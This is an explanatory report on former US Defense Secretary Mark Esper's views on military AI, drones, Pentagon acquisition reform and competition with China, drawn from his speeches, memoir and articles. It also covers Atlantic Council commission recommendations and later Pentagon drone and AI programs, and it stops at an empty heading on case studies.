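# Mark Esper on AI, Military Technology and Competition with China since 2020

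## Mark Esper's career and his account of China and technology in A Sacred Oath

Mark Esper is a former US Army officer, congressional aide and defense-industry lobbyist who ran the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) from July 2019 until President Donald Trump fired him in November 2020. Since then he has repeatedly complained that the American military takes too long to buy and use what American companies invent, while China, the rival he considers most dangerous, moves faster. His memoir, *A Sacred Oath* (2022), is his fullest account of his time in charge.

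Esper was born in Pennsylvania in 1964, graduated from West Point in 1986 and fought in the 1991 Gulf War with the 101st Airborne Division. *About Dr. Mark T. Esper*, on his website, also lists ten years of active duty, several national-security jobs in Congress, two years as a Pentagon official under George W. Bush and a seat on a congressional commission that studies China. In 2010 he became vice president for government relations at Raytheon, the missile and radar maker, and he stayed until Trump made him secretary of the Army in 2017. His worry about China and technology is older than that appointment. On a 2023 podcast from Intercontinental Exchange, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, he recalled that Senator Fred Thompson, his boss around 2000, was one of a handful of senators who warned against giving China access to top American technology. He said the story is also in his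 memoir.

After leaving office, Esper went into venture capital, where he was working by July 2022. By early 2023 he was a partner at Red Cell Partners, which founds and funds start-ups, and chair of the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point. A November 2025 interview reposted on his website gives his Red Cell titles as managing partner and chairman of the national security practice. He also sits on the boards of two policy organizations, the Atlantic Council and the McCain Institute. He has served on the board of Epirus, which makes microwave weapons for disabling drones, though his website does not list it among his current roles. Firms like Red Cell and Epirus gain when the Pentagon buys from start-ups, which is most relevant to his later interviews.

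### AI policy while he was secretary

The clearest statement of Esper's views in office is *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, his November 2019 speech to a body that Congress had set up to study AI. He argued that "We have to get there first" because the first country to master AI would hold a decisive edge in combat "for many, many years".

His evidence was the Gulf War, in which American smart bombs, stealth aircraft and satellite navigation had made Soviet equipment look obsolete. The example partly supports him. These technologies mattered in 1991 because units in the desert had them, so the example is about fielding technology at least as much as inventing it. It also suggests that a lead does not last. Esper described a Russian attack in July 2014, 23 years after the Gulf War, as the moment the world saw how far America's rivals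 had come. In that attack, drones, cyberattacks and then artillery wrecked a Ukrainian force in minutes. Esper gave no reason to think an AI lead would last that long.

Esper argued that the United States has to convert a huge existing force to AI-enabled systems, whereas Beijing believes it can skip a generation and build the new ones directly. He cited cheap, long-range autonomous submarines as a counter to American naval power, and said Chinese manufacturers were advertising drones as capable of fully autonomous lethal strikes. If his argument is right, a large stock of good older weapons is partly a handicap, an idea that recurs in much of what he has said since.

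When asked about priorities, Esper ranked AI ahead of directed energy (lasers and microwaves) and hypersonic weapons (maneuverable missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound), because AI would help the military use and maintain the others. He gave the example of a tank crew. Today people scan the battlefield and call out targets. AI connected to the sensors would tell a civilian truck from a tank within milliseconds, identify which vehicle had its turret pointed at the crew, and swing the gun toward it. A person would then decide whether to fire. Esper did not say how much of a check that decision would be once the machine had sorted the targets and aimed the gun.

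Esper relied on the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to spread AI through the military. Its work included predicting when equipment would need repair, defending networks and, more ambitiously, joint warfighting. The Pentagon had founded it in June 2018, a year before he took over the department, and merged it into a new Chief Digital and AI Office in 2022. Esper wanted the JAIC to have enough power to overcome a slow purchasing system. He said the system's biggest problem was a culture that avoids risk.

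In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. They grew out of a report by the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory panel, which Esper had praised at the 2019 event.

- Responsible: people use judgment and care in developing and using AI, and they remain answerable for it.
- Equitable: the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the staff involved understand how a system works, and can audit its data, design and methods.
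- Reliable: each system has defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses for as long as it is in service.
- Governable: the people in charge can detect unintended behavior and switch off a system that shows it.

None of the five forbids an autonomous weapon, meaning one that can select and attack targets by itself once a person has activated it.

Esper made the case again at a JAIC symposium in September 2020, where he presented AI as a race between great powers, according to *Esper Says Artificial Intelligence Will Change the Battlefield* (Garamone, 2020). He had softened his claim a little, saying in the text published by the Department of Defense that those who first harness such technologies "often have a decisive advantage". It is doubtful how far the rest of the Pentagon shared his ranking of AI as the top priority. The think tank CNAS (2020)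 quoted him putting AI first at his confirmation hearing, but it found that Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's research chief, had changed his own list of priority technologies about four times between April 2018 and July 2020, with AI moving up and down it.

### What the memoir says about China

*A Sacred Oath* is 752 pages long. Mark Esper's website also has a long third-person account of his tenure, with anecdotes and achievements that, according to the site, come from the book. The account is a summary by an interested party, and it is slightly careless, dating his confirmation as Army secretary to 2019, two years late. But it describes the defense policy in detail.

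In Brookings' *The National Defense Strategy and Great Power Competition* (2022), a public conversation with the defense scholar Michael O'Hanlon, Esper said that *A Sacred Oath* devotes a chapter to China. The two situations that worried him most were a clash between American and Chinese forces in the South China Sea and a move against Taiwan, whether by invasion, isolation or covert action. The book argues, he said, that "strategic ambiguity", the US policy of not saying whether it would defend Taiwan, has run its course. It also names India as the most important partnership for the United States to build.

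Esper calls China the "pacing threat", the rival whose strength sets the standard for US military planning. He was already using the term in office, where he ordered that half of the National Defense University's curriculum focus on China and said, "I've made China the pacing threat for our armed services," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Mark Esper details 'vigorous' Defense Department reorientation to confront China's rise*.

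Esper has given different accounts of whether ranking China above Russia was his own idea. The National Defense Strategy of January 2018, which the Pentagon wrote under his predecessor Jim Mattis, named competition with both countries as its principal priorities. In the 2019 speech Esper said that the strategy put China first and Russia second, and at Brookings he again credited it with making China number one. In the 2025 interview on his website, he said that the first Trump administration had put both countries in the top tier and that he had added "additional spin" by placing China clearly above Russia. The latest version fits the text of the strategy best. But the change in his account is a reason for some caution about his memoir, which is good evidence of what he thinks mattered but weaker evidence of who decided what.

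### The ten objectives and the fight over old programs

Esper's main response to China was managerial. Strategies are often well written, he told the Brookings audience, and the hard part is carrying them out; as Army secretary he had seen little work done on the 2018 one. So in October 2019 he gave Pentagon leaders ten objectives. As Mark Esper's website lists them, they were to:

- review, update and approve all war plans for China and Russia;
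- put into practice new readiness schemes, among them an Immediate Response Force of units ready to leave for war within days;
- move forces around the world to match the strategy;
- reach a higher level of readiness and sustain it;
- draw up one coordinated plan for strengthening allies and building partners;
- reform the Pentagon, including the "Fourth Estate", its name for the defense agencies that sit outside the military services;
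- focus the department on China;
- modernize the force by investing in "game-changing technologies";
- establish realistic joint war games, exercises and training;
- develop a joint warfighting concept, a shared account of how the services would fight together, and eventually turn it into doctrine.

One of the ten items on the list concerns technology, and none mentions AI by name. Most concern plans, readiness and management. Esper gave his own assessment in a video recorded in July 2020, reporting good progress on most of the items.

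The website refers to eleven modernization "game changers" and names seven: AI, hypersonics, quantum science, biotechnology, directed energy, microelectronics and 5G networks. Esper and his deputy put billions of extra dollars into these areas, and the fiscal 2021 budget request for research and development was the largest in the Pentagon's history. The website credits Esper with fielding AI faster through the JAIC, and with the department's first data strategy and the AI ethical principles. It also says that if one technology was critical to winning against China and Russia, it was AI.

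Nearly all of this consists of money, offices and documents. Hypersonic weapons are among the few weapons promised by a specific date. The Pentagon planned to start fielding them in 2023, but the Army missed that date after a series of failed and cancelled tests.

The boldest plan was Battle Force 2045, a proposed navy of more than 500 ships, of which 140 to 240 would be uncrewed or able to sail without a crew. It allowed for as few as eight large aircraft carriers, down from eleven, and up to six light ones. The carrier *Ford* cost over $17 billion and took more than 15 years to build. The website's argument is that the Navy could have had four attack submarines for the same time and money, and that submarines spend more of their lives at sea and are harder for an enemy to hit. Esper doubted that carriers would survive a war with China. He wanted three new attack submarines a year as soon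 as possible, but through 2025 American shipyards were still delivering fewer than two a year.

A Sacred Oath presents the Pentagon itself as Esper's main obstacle apart from Trump. When the services wanted more money from his office, he told them they would get none until he had new war plans, a joint warfighting concept and clear evidence that they had done "the hard work of reform" in their own departments. He had already put the Army's programs through reviews called Night Court, and he took the same approach to the Pentagon's Fourth Estate agencies, which spent over $100 billion a year. He placed them under the Chief Management Officer and made them take part in the annual budget process as the services did. The regional commanders resisted his plan for allies the most, and it took months just to get each of them to pick five to eight top-priority countries.

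According to the website, some people objected because they dislike change and others because they saw their programs under threat. That is probably true, but it is only one side's account. A commander who objects to losing an exercise program may be protecting their own program, or may know something about the region that the secretary does not, and the secretary's recollection is a poor way to tell which. *A Sacred Oath* can establish what Esper wanted and the reasons he remembers having, but other sources are needed to show whether his changes worked or even survived him. Congress abolished the post of Chief Management Officer in January 2021, less than two months after he left.

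### The reviews

Reviewers might have provided some of that outside check, but they focused mostly on Trump. The Guardian called the book "scary and sobering" and emphasized its portrait of a president unfit for office. The Washington Examiner's *'Making Lemonade'* took its title from a chapter about turning Trump's demands into policy that Esper could defend. The New York Sun's hostile review, *Esper offers a self righteous canon of the never trump movement*, argued that Esper should have refused the promotion if he had problems of conscience with Trump.

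Another attack came from *Ego before Party*, an article in The American Mind, a journal of the conservative Claremont Institute. The article says it is based on "initial reviews and press reports", and it does not discuss Esper's China policy or AI. It defends Trump over Afghanistan and over striking drug labs in Mexico. Its constitutional objection deserves more respect, since it does not depend on having read the 752-page book. The article argues that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so an appointee who makes himself a "circuit breaker" is claiming an authority that nobody elected him to hold.

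Thomas F. Lynch III (2022) criticized Esper from the opposite direction in a review, also titled *A Sacred Oath*, for the National Defense University's journal. His criticism was more damaging because it used the book's own text. Esper says he stayed in office because a successor might have carried out Trump's worst ideas. But in chapter 18 he reports that friends told him Trump would not fire him with an election coming. Lynch argued that if they were right, Esper had leverage and should have threatened to resign, which he never did.

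Lynch did not assess the China strategy or the technology programs either, but one of his points is relevant to both. He wrote that secretaries of defense have usually drawn their authority from very senior government service, relevant experience in industry or the president's trust. In his view Esper, whom he describes as a midlevel lobbyist, had none of these. A secretary without that authority would have had trouble forcing the services to give up programs, whatever the merits of his list. It is hard to say how much this mattered, since stronger secretaries have also failed to force such cuts.

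John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, who had published a critical memoir of his own, gave the most favorable judgment of the book's material on management. In an extract from *'A Sacred Oath' Review* displayed on Esper's website, Bolton called the book "a work of history" and recommended its account of running the department. The extract does not address whether Esper's program succeeded.

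### How he presented the book in July 2022

At Brookings, O'Hanlon began by asking about strategy rather than Trump. Asked to summarize the ten objectives, Esper named China as the pacing threat, the readiness concepts, the war plans, the warfighting concept and the plan for allies, but left out modernization. He also never brought up AI, the technology he had ranked first in 2019, although O'Hanlon included it in a list of technologies in a question. One shouldn't make too much of this, because the audience wanted to hear about Taiwan and Ukraine, and ChatGPT was still four months away.

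Esper thought that the Biden administration had kept many of his policies. Lloyd Austin, his successor, still treated China as the pacing threat, "although they call it the challenge". Work on the warfighting concept was well under way, naval patrols to contest Chinese claims in the South China Sea had continued, and American forces in Europe were moving east as he had wanted. He qualified the comparison because he had seen only a page-and-a-half summary of the new defense strategy. He also complained that the Army, which had reformed itself to find money for new weapons, was now losing funds to services that had not.

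Esper discussed the adoption problem only because a Voice of America reporter asked whether America was falling behind. The reporter cited a warning from Cameron Holt, an Air Force general, that China was getting new military equipment five to six times faster than the United States. Esper neither accepted nor disputed the figure. He said that nobody innovates better than Americans, but that the Chinese steal the results and then adapt, integrate and build them more quickly. He added that they have no Congress or interest groups to slow them down.

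These two explanations call for different remedies. If theft is the main problem, the United States should guard its designs and screen Chinese investment, both of which Esper recommended. But theft does not explain why the Pentagon is slow to buy products that American companies already offer, which was the problem Esper was discussing by the end of his answer. He said the difficulty was getting innovation "to DOD and out the door", and he knew this from venture capital, where he saw what young companies went through when they tried to sell to the military.

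## Signed articles on AI readiness and Ukraine's drones

Esper had put his complaint about slow adoption in writing a year before the Brookings event. In *Winning the Future with Artificial Intelligence*, Esper (2021) asked Congress, which was then considering the defense budget, to keep in mind the goal of making the armed forces "AI-ready by 2025". The essay appeared on June 17, 2021, on the website of the Modern War Institute, where he was already distinguished chair. His other long article on military technology, from September 2024, is about Ukraine's drones. He chose the subject and made the argument himself in both articles, so they are better guides to his opinions than a website's summary of his memoir.

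### The essay on AI readiness

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Esper had addressed in 2019, set the 2025 target in its final report in March 2021. Esper called the target crucial. He also wrote that AI would bring "decisive and enduring advantages to whoever harnesses it first", dropping the "often" that had qualified his argument for moving quickly in September 2020.

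Esper listed four things the Pentagon has to bring together: standardized and shared data, AI models, cybersecurity, and a network such as 5G that can carry the results to troops. If the Army wanted software that spots enemy vehicles in aerial video, for example, the services would have to label and share their footage in the same way, someone would have to train a model on it, the footage and model would have to be secure from enemy tampering, and the results would have to reach units in the field in time. Esper thought getting the services to share data was the most important step. He compared the job to renovating a house, where the plumbing and wiring come before the quartz countertops. Later in the essay he wrote that changing the workforce was perhaps the hardest task of all, though people are not on his list of four.

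To pay for this, he wanted the defense budget to grow by 3–5 percent a year after inflation. He did not explain why AI readiness required that rate, which a bipartisan commission had already recommended in 2018 for defense as a whole. The Pentagon's budget was then about $700 billion, so 3 percent growth would have added $21 billion in the first year. The NSCAI wanted AI research spending to rise from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion a year by 2025, as Marine Corps Times (2021) reported, and $21 billion is about three times that increase. Data, networks and training cost money too, but here the essay reads like a case for a bigger defense budget with AI as its best example.

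### Night Court

The rest of the money was to come from cutting legacy systems, older weapons and programs whose upkeep competes with newer technology. As evidence that this can work, Esper cited Night Court, a review he started as Army secretary in 2018. He and the Army's other leaders examined more than 500 programs and cancelled or shrank those that did not support the service's modernization priorities. Esper wrote that this moved over $30 billion, and that a second round in 2019 found another $13 billion.

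Both totals match what the Army said at the time, but they cover several years. According to the U.S. Army's *Back in session*, the $30 billion was for the period through 2024, or about $6 billion a year, around 3 percent of the Army's budget. Cox (2020) reported in *Army Kills Laser-Guided Rocket, Cuts Bradley Buy in 'Night Court' Session* that the first round ended 93 programs and reduced another 93. The Army did not publish a list, but reporters obtained some of the documents. When the reported total was still $25 billion, Bertuca and Tressel (2019) reported in *Army 'Night Court' deep cuts revealed as Esper eyes expanding process Pentagon-wide* that $15 billion of it came from programs the Army had eliminated or reduced.

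The later rounds are less encouraging. In the second, the Army planned to end 41 programs and reduce or delay 39, to save $13.5 billion over five years, Defense News reported in February 2020. Ryan McCarthy, who had succeeded Esper as Army secretary, called that round "much more tepid". Defense News (2020) also reported that the same budget returned nearly $200 million to 12 programs that had lost money in the first round. McCarthy's successor, Christine Wormuth, then stopped the reviews because there was no more "low-hanging fruit", according to Defense Daily's *Wormuth Says Army's Moved On From 'Night Court' Reviews*. Night Court therefore shows that a determined secretary can make large cuts once, but it is poor evidence that the whole Pentagon could keep making them, as Esper wanted.

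It is not an example of paying for AI either. The savings went to six priorities, which The Fiscal Times listed as long-range precision fires, next-generation combat vehicles, future vertical lift (new helicopters and similar aircraft), the Army network, air and missile defense, and soldier lethality. Of these, the network comes closest to one of Esper's four ingredients. Some of the vertical-lift money went to a new scout helicopter, which the Army cancelled in February 2024 after spending about $2 billion on it, partly because the war in Ukraine had shown that cheap drones could do much of the scouting.

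### What became of the 2025 target

Esper's essay gives no way to tell whether the armed forces have become AI-ready. He asked the Pentagon to set schedule and performance objectives, but the only standard he offered was that the military should adopt new technology at "a pace and scale that creates uncertainty in the minds of our adversaries". Nobody in Washington can measure an adversary's uncertainty, which may also have other causes.

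*AI and Warfare*, a chapter of NSCAI's final report, is a little more definite. It defines an AI-ready force as one whose members have basic digital skills and the infrastructure and software for "ubiquitous AI integration in training, exercises, and operations". The commission also told the Pentagon to set performance goals for readiness by the end of 2021.

By that definition the Pentagon missed the target. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the congressional watchdog, found that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI workforce or the jobs that need AI skills. All three of the report's recommendations were still open in September 2025, though the Pentagon had partly addressed one and estimated that it would finish another in March 2027.

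Ordinary use of AI did spread very fast, but only after the deadline. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff commercial AI models, in December 2025, three weeks before the target year ended. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes an official as saying that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used the portal and about 500,000 used generative AI nearly every day. About 80,000 had used generative AI before the portal launched. These figures are counts of users, and much of the use is back-office work. Fortune (2026) noted in June that it was still unclear whether the work was any good.

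The war with Iran that began in February 2026 is better evidence of readiness. In its first 24 hours, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. A force that fights this way is hard to call unready for AI, although Kane and Chaudhry also wrote that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications in that war were correct. In the latest public test results, from 2024, Maven identified 60 percent of objects correctly and human analysts 84 percent. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, so he would probably want more testing. Whatever his views, the Pentagon missed its own July 2026 deadline for holding its first AI demonstrations.

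Their article also provides a rough check on Esper's four ingredients. Models have come furthest, mostly because companies were building them for other customers anyway. Since May 2026 the Pentagon has had eight authorized suppliers for its most highly classified networks, up from one. Data is well behind. The Pentagon has no unified system for giving models the operational data they need, and its contracts often leave it without the right to train AI on data from its own operations. Security approval for a single system can take 12 to 18 months, by which time a supplier may have replaced the model several times. Esper's advice to start with the underlying infrastructure was good, but the Pentagon has largely started with the models.

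### The article on Ukraine

Esper's second long article, *America's Future Advantage Depends on Quick Adoption of Advanced Tech*, appeared in Military Times on September 14, 2024. Red Cell, his venture firm, reprinted it on its website. The Air Force Times version ends with a note that he is a partner and board member at Red Cell, so readers could see that he had a financial interest in faster purchasing.

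When Esper was a platoon leader, he wrote, it took a couple of infantrymen to destroy a tank, from at most 3,750 meters away. A drone can now do it from much farther away, with a better success rate and at much lower cost. He added that drones depend more on software than older weapons do, so Ukraine can adapt them as enemy tactics change, whereas hardware leaves many American weapons "trapped in time". He concluded that the Pentagon should spend far more on AI and robotics, adopt commercial standards, put its data in one central repository and test prototypes more aggressively. He said it should also be willing to deploy needed systems before it is fully confident in them, while following the ethical principles he had approved in 2020.

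Esper gave two figures, and both are reasonable. The first was that Ukraine had destroyed over 10,000 Russian vehicles, nearly a third of them tanks. Ukraine's General Staff was claiming more than 8,000 tanks at the time. Oryx, which counts only losses it can confirm from photographs and video, had about 3,300. That is close to Esper's number, although it includes tanks that the Russians abandoned or the Ukrainians captured. The second figure was that Kyiv was acquiring well over 50,000 drones a month. It came from a former US official on a panel that Esper co-led, and if anything it was low. Ukraine's defense ministry said it bought more than 1.5 million first-person-view drones (small craft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera) in 2024, or about 125,000 a month. It planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025, or 375,000 a month.

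He was less reliable about his own record. He wrote that unmanned systems, AI and robotics had been his "top modernization objectives" both as Army secretary and as secretary of defense. AI was a top objective when he was secretary of defense, but drones were not among the Army's six priorities of 2018, although the programs for combat vehicles and aircraft included some uncrewed models. He was more candid in the November 2025 interview on his website, where he said that if he were Army secretary today he "would prioritize drones", citing the war in Ukraine.

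His earlier articles on the war fit this second account. In a Fox News piece for the war's first anniversary in February 2023, reposted on his website as *War in Ukraine*, he wanted Washington to send missiles and train Ukrainian pilots on F-16s. A year later, in *We must help Ukraine now or fight costlier wars later* on CNN's website, Esper (2024) worried about artillery shells and air defenses. Neither piece mentions drones. Both are mainly about resolve. He argued that if America abandons Ukraine, Xi Jinping will think it would abandon Taiwan too, and a Chinese attack becomes more likely. This is plausible but very hard to test, since Beijing has many other reasons to attack or to hold back. He gave no evidence for his main precedent, that the withdrawal from Afghanistan emboldened Russia to invade Ukraine. He also did not address the obvious objection that air-defense missiles sent to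 Kyiv are not available for Taipei.

### How far Ukraine's lessons carry

Esper was right that drones had become central to the war. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. But they found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones never reached their targets, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the pilots. Jamming was a major cause. The claim of "better success" is therefore doubtful, at least for a single shot. The claim about cost is much stronger. At around $500 each, even ten drones for one tank would cost far less than a guided anti-tank missile. Ukraine also relied on drones partly because it was short of shells, a shortage Esper had written about for CNN seven months earlier.

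The war also supports Esper's point about software and the need to adapt quickly, but it undermines his belief that a lead will last. If one side can change its drones in weeks, so can the other. Russia copied Ukraine's methods, and from 2024 it used large numbers of drones guided through a thin fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot stop. Ukraine then did the same. This does not look like the "enduring" advantage for the first mover that Esper promised in 2021, yet in the 2024 article he was still saying that America must master these technologies first and then stay ahead.

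Defending Taiwan with drones would be harder than defending Ukraine. The strait is about 80 miles wide at its narrowest, and most first-person-view drones fly 15 miles or less. Taiwanese soldiers could use them against landing craft near the beaches. American forces arriving from Japan or Guam would need larger, longer-range drones, which cost more, and they could not truck in supplies from a friendly neighbor as Ukraine does from Poland. Esper wrote that producing enough drones for a swarm "is not an arduous task". That was true of Ukraine, but its manufacturers have relied heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics, and a 2019 law bars the Pentagon from buying drones with key Chinese components.

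The riskiest part of his advice is deploying systems at less than full confidence. This makes sense for a cheap attack drone, because one that loses its signal and lands in a field wastes only a few hundred dollars. But mistakes by software that picks targets can kill the wrong people, and Esper did not distinguish between the two. He did ask for more testing in the same sentence, but the Pentagon has since sped up deployment and cut back on testing. Kane and Chaudhry reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, and that since January 2026 the Pentagon has required its staff to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release.

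### American drone policy since 2023

Before Esper's article, the Pentagon had already started to act on some of these lessons. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to counter China's larger numbers. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Hegseth had also told the services to treat small drones like ammunition and let commanders in the field buy their own.

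Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that the Army announced a $1 billion plan in December 2025 for about 340,000 small drones over two years. That works out to under $3,000 a drone, a price Esper would presumably like, and about 14,000 drones a month, well below the rate that shocked him in 2024. Ukraine planned to buy more drones in an average month of 2025 than the Army's plan covers in two years.

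The Pentagon chooses suppliers through competitions called Gauntlets. Eleven companies made the leaderboard of the first Gauntlet, which ended in March 2026. Roblin (2026) reported that August, in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, that parts shortages had slowed their deliveries. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the top performers after the second Gauntlet.

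Most of the systems that have reached the troops so far are for defense. The Pentagon said it had delivered more than 25,000 systems to Central Command in 2026 for about $782 million. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026), over 24,000 of them were for stopping enemy drones and only about 1,300 were attack drones. Central Command covers the Middle East, while Esper worries mainly about the Pacific.

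On October 14, 2026, Hegseth asked for an additional one-time investment of roughly $50 billion to mass-produce autonomous and robotic systems. Oliverio noted that this was separate from the $53.6 billion for drones, counter-drone systems and related work in the fiscal 2027 budget request. Hegseth spoke of "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack systems that year and millions later. The Army had scheduled tens of thousands of small drones for 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027.

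Hegseth wanted the $50 billion to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. In June, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had said that if reconciliation failed, the Pentagon would have to consider giving up some "exquisite weapons" to buy cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Esper had argued something close to this in 2021. By November, Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, was saying that the full $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen". Senate appropriators instead put nearly $69 billion of the money into a $1.1 trillion Pentagon spending bill, with drones, munitions and the Golden Dome missile shield as priorities, and other military programs may have to cover the cost (Newsroom America,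 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*).

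## The Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption

The 2026 dispute over drone money is partly about how Congress allocates the Pentagon's budget, which Esper spent much of 2022 and 2023 trying to change. In June 2022 the Atlantic Council launched a commission led by Esper and Deborah Lee James, Air Force secretary under Barack Obama. According to Aviation Week's *Why Is Engaging Entrepreneurship In Defense So Hard?*, it was first called the Commission on Improving DoD Engagement with New Companies and Innovators. It had become the Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption by April 2023, when it published an interim report. The final report followed in January 2024.

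Several commissioners knew the Pentagon's buying system from senior jobs there. Robert Work had been deputy secretary of defense, Ellen Lord had run Pentagon acquisition while Esper was secretary, and James Geurts had run acquisition for the Navy. Others were investors from firms such as Lux Capital and Carlyle. A separate group of "industry commissioners" came from companies including Palantir, Booz Allen Hamilton and Primer, a military AI firm. Staff wrote both reports. The *Atlantic Council Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption interim report* is by Lofgren, McNamara and Modigliani (2023), and the final report, *Atlantic Council Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption*, is by McNamara, Modigliani and colleagues (2024). Eric Lofgren left in February 2023 and joined the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee.

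It is hard to say how much of the work reflects Esper's own opinions. He and James wrote the report's foreword but not its body, as Breaking Defense's *Congress should give Pentagon more flexibility in buying, budgeting, report urges* (2023) noted, and a disclaimer attributes the recommendations to the authors alone. A month later, Esper and James wrote in Defense One's *Want More Pentagon Innovation?* (2023) that the commissioners had supported the interim report unanimously, but this doesn't show that Esper agreed with every recommendation.

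The foreword is better evidence, but it mentions eight of the ten recommendations and so does little to distinguish among them. Esper and James were more selective in their articles. *To deter conflict, the Pentagon must accelerate innovation adoption*, published in The Hill in March 2023, promoted managing programs as portfolios, merging budget lines, and lowering barriers for private companies, partly by raising the standing of the Defense Innovation Unit. Their Defense One article that May returned to portfolios and budget flexibility. These are the proposals most safely attributed to Esper, though James also signed both articles.

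### An adoption problem

Esper and James wrote in the foreword that America has no trouble innovating but has "an innovation adoption problem". The line comes from Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who used it before Congress in 2018. Schmidt Futures, which he co-founded, later sponsored the commission.

The argument behind the slogan is that the Pentagon still buys technology under rules designed when it paid for more research than anyone else in the world. By 2020 the federal share of American research spending had fallen below 20 percent, and most of the important new technology was coming from companies with other customers, so the Pentagon now has to follow the market it once led.

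McNamara and colleagues gave the invented example of a company that demonstrates a swarm of small undersea surveillance drones at a big naval exercise in 2024. If the admirals want the drones, someone must first write a requirement, a formal statement of what the military needs, and get it through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). They wanted senior officials to step in whenever this took more than six months for software or twelve for hardware. The Navy then needs a budget line, and because it draws up budgets two to three years ahead, the money might arrive in 2026 or 2027. The contract comes after that. Esper and James put the period without funding at 18 to 24 months.

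These delays overlap, so one can't simply add them up. The final report estimates that two to four years often pass between a successful demonstration and a purchase in quantity. Meanwhile the company has to pay its engineers and keep its investors patient, perhaps with an order for a few prototypes. Many small firms run out of money in this gap, which the industry calls the "valley of death". In the report's improved version of the story, the company has a production contract within sixty days and the Navy is using the drones in 2025.

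Steven Grundman, a former Pentagon official for industrial affairs, argued in Aviation Week that the deeper problem is that the Pentagon is the only American buyer of complex weapons and uses that power to dictate what its suppliers make. No customer had asked for a smartphone before the iPhone. If Grundman is right, faster budgeting would mostly help the Pentagon buy things it had already thought of. The commission partly met this objection by asking for a quick way to approve commercial products that nobody in the military had specified.

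### The ten recommendations

Nine of the ten recommendations needed Congress to do something, by Breaking Defense's count. The table follows the final report.

| Recommendation | What changes | Who must act | Obstacle it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portfolios | Five acquisition offices manage related programs together | Congress, Pentagon acquisition chief, services | Separate, rigid programs |
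| 2. Budget lines | At least 200 fewer lines a year for three years | Deputy secretary, acquisition heads, appropriators | Money tied to narrow purposes |
| 3. Moving money | Larger transfers go ahead unless Congress objects within 30 days | Appropriations committees | Waiting for approval in advance |
| 4. Defense Innovation Unit | Reports to the deputy secretary, with more staff and money | Congress, Pentagon | Weak links with commercial firms |
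| 5. Private capital | Small-business research grants open to firms that venture funds own | Congress, Small Business Administration, services | Start-ups shut out of grants |
| 6. Incentives | Over $20 billion more for purchases; special accounting rules start at $100 million | Congress, Pentagon | Few large orders, high compliance costs |
| 7. Budget documents | Six-page program summaries and a live database | Pentagon comptroller and AI office | Tens of thousands of pages of paperwork |
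| 8. Bridge fund | $250 million for up to five products that succeed in exercises | Congress | The wait after a demonstration |
| 9. Space Development Agency model | Small, fast-buying units take over chosen areas | Services, Congress | Attachment to older systems |
| 10. Requirements | A simpler JCIDS and a quick check for commercial products | Vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, services | Slow, overly detailed requirements |

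None of the recommendations is specifically about AI, and they mention the Pentagon's AI office mainly as the builder of a budget database. They also contain little about culture. The commission's report lists eight obstacles, including a workforce that gets little reward for taking risks, but it ties only the tenth recommendation to that obstacle. In 2019, Esper had called culture the biggest problem, and in the Atlantic Council's 2022 launch announcement he spoke of modernizing the acquisition "system and culture".

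The portfolio proposal concerns program executive officers, who each oversee a group of related programs. Every program has its own requirement, budget and contracts, so when one stalls and another finds a better product, the officer often can't move money from the first to the second. Under the proposal, the officer would instead get a short statement of what the whole group must achieve, and could start, stop or combine projects. A command-and-control office might pay for one shared software base and let many small companies write applications for it. The commission wanted five offices to try this for three years, with $20 million a year each, or $300 million in all. Esper and James called it an experiment, and wanted the services to expand it only if it worked.

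Portfolios help little if the Pentagon can't easily move money within them. Its investment budget had more than 1,700 lines, over 700 of them below $20 million. The Pentagon needed advance approval from four congressional committees to move more than $10 million or 20 percent of a line, whichever was less, so the limit on a $20 million line was $4 million. Under the commission's plan, if a design delay left one program with $50 million it couldn't yet spend, the service could move the money to a program that was ready to expand production unless Congress objected within thirty days. Transfers to anything Congress had specifically cut or refused to fund would still need its advance approval.

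The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which the Pentagon opened in Silicon Valley in 2015, finds commercial products that could solve military problems and helps the services buy them. It reported to the Pentagon's research chief while Esper was secretary in 2019 and 2020, though Esper could have moved it higher. The commission wanted it to report to the deputy secretary, who has more power to make the services cooperate, and to fill its new posts with people from purchasing offices.

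### Two of the case studies

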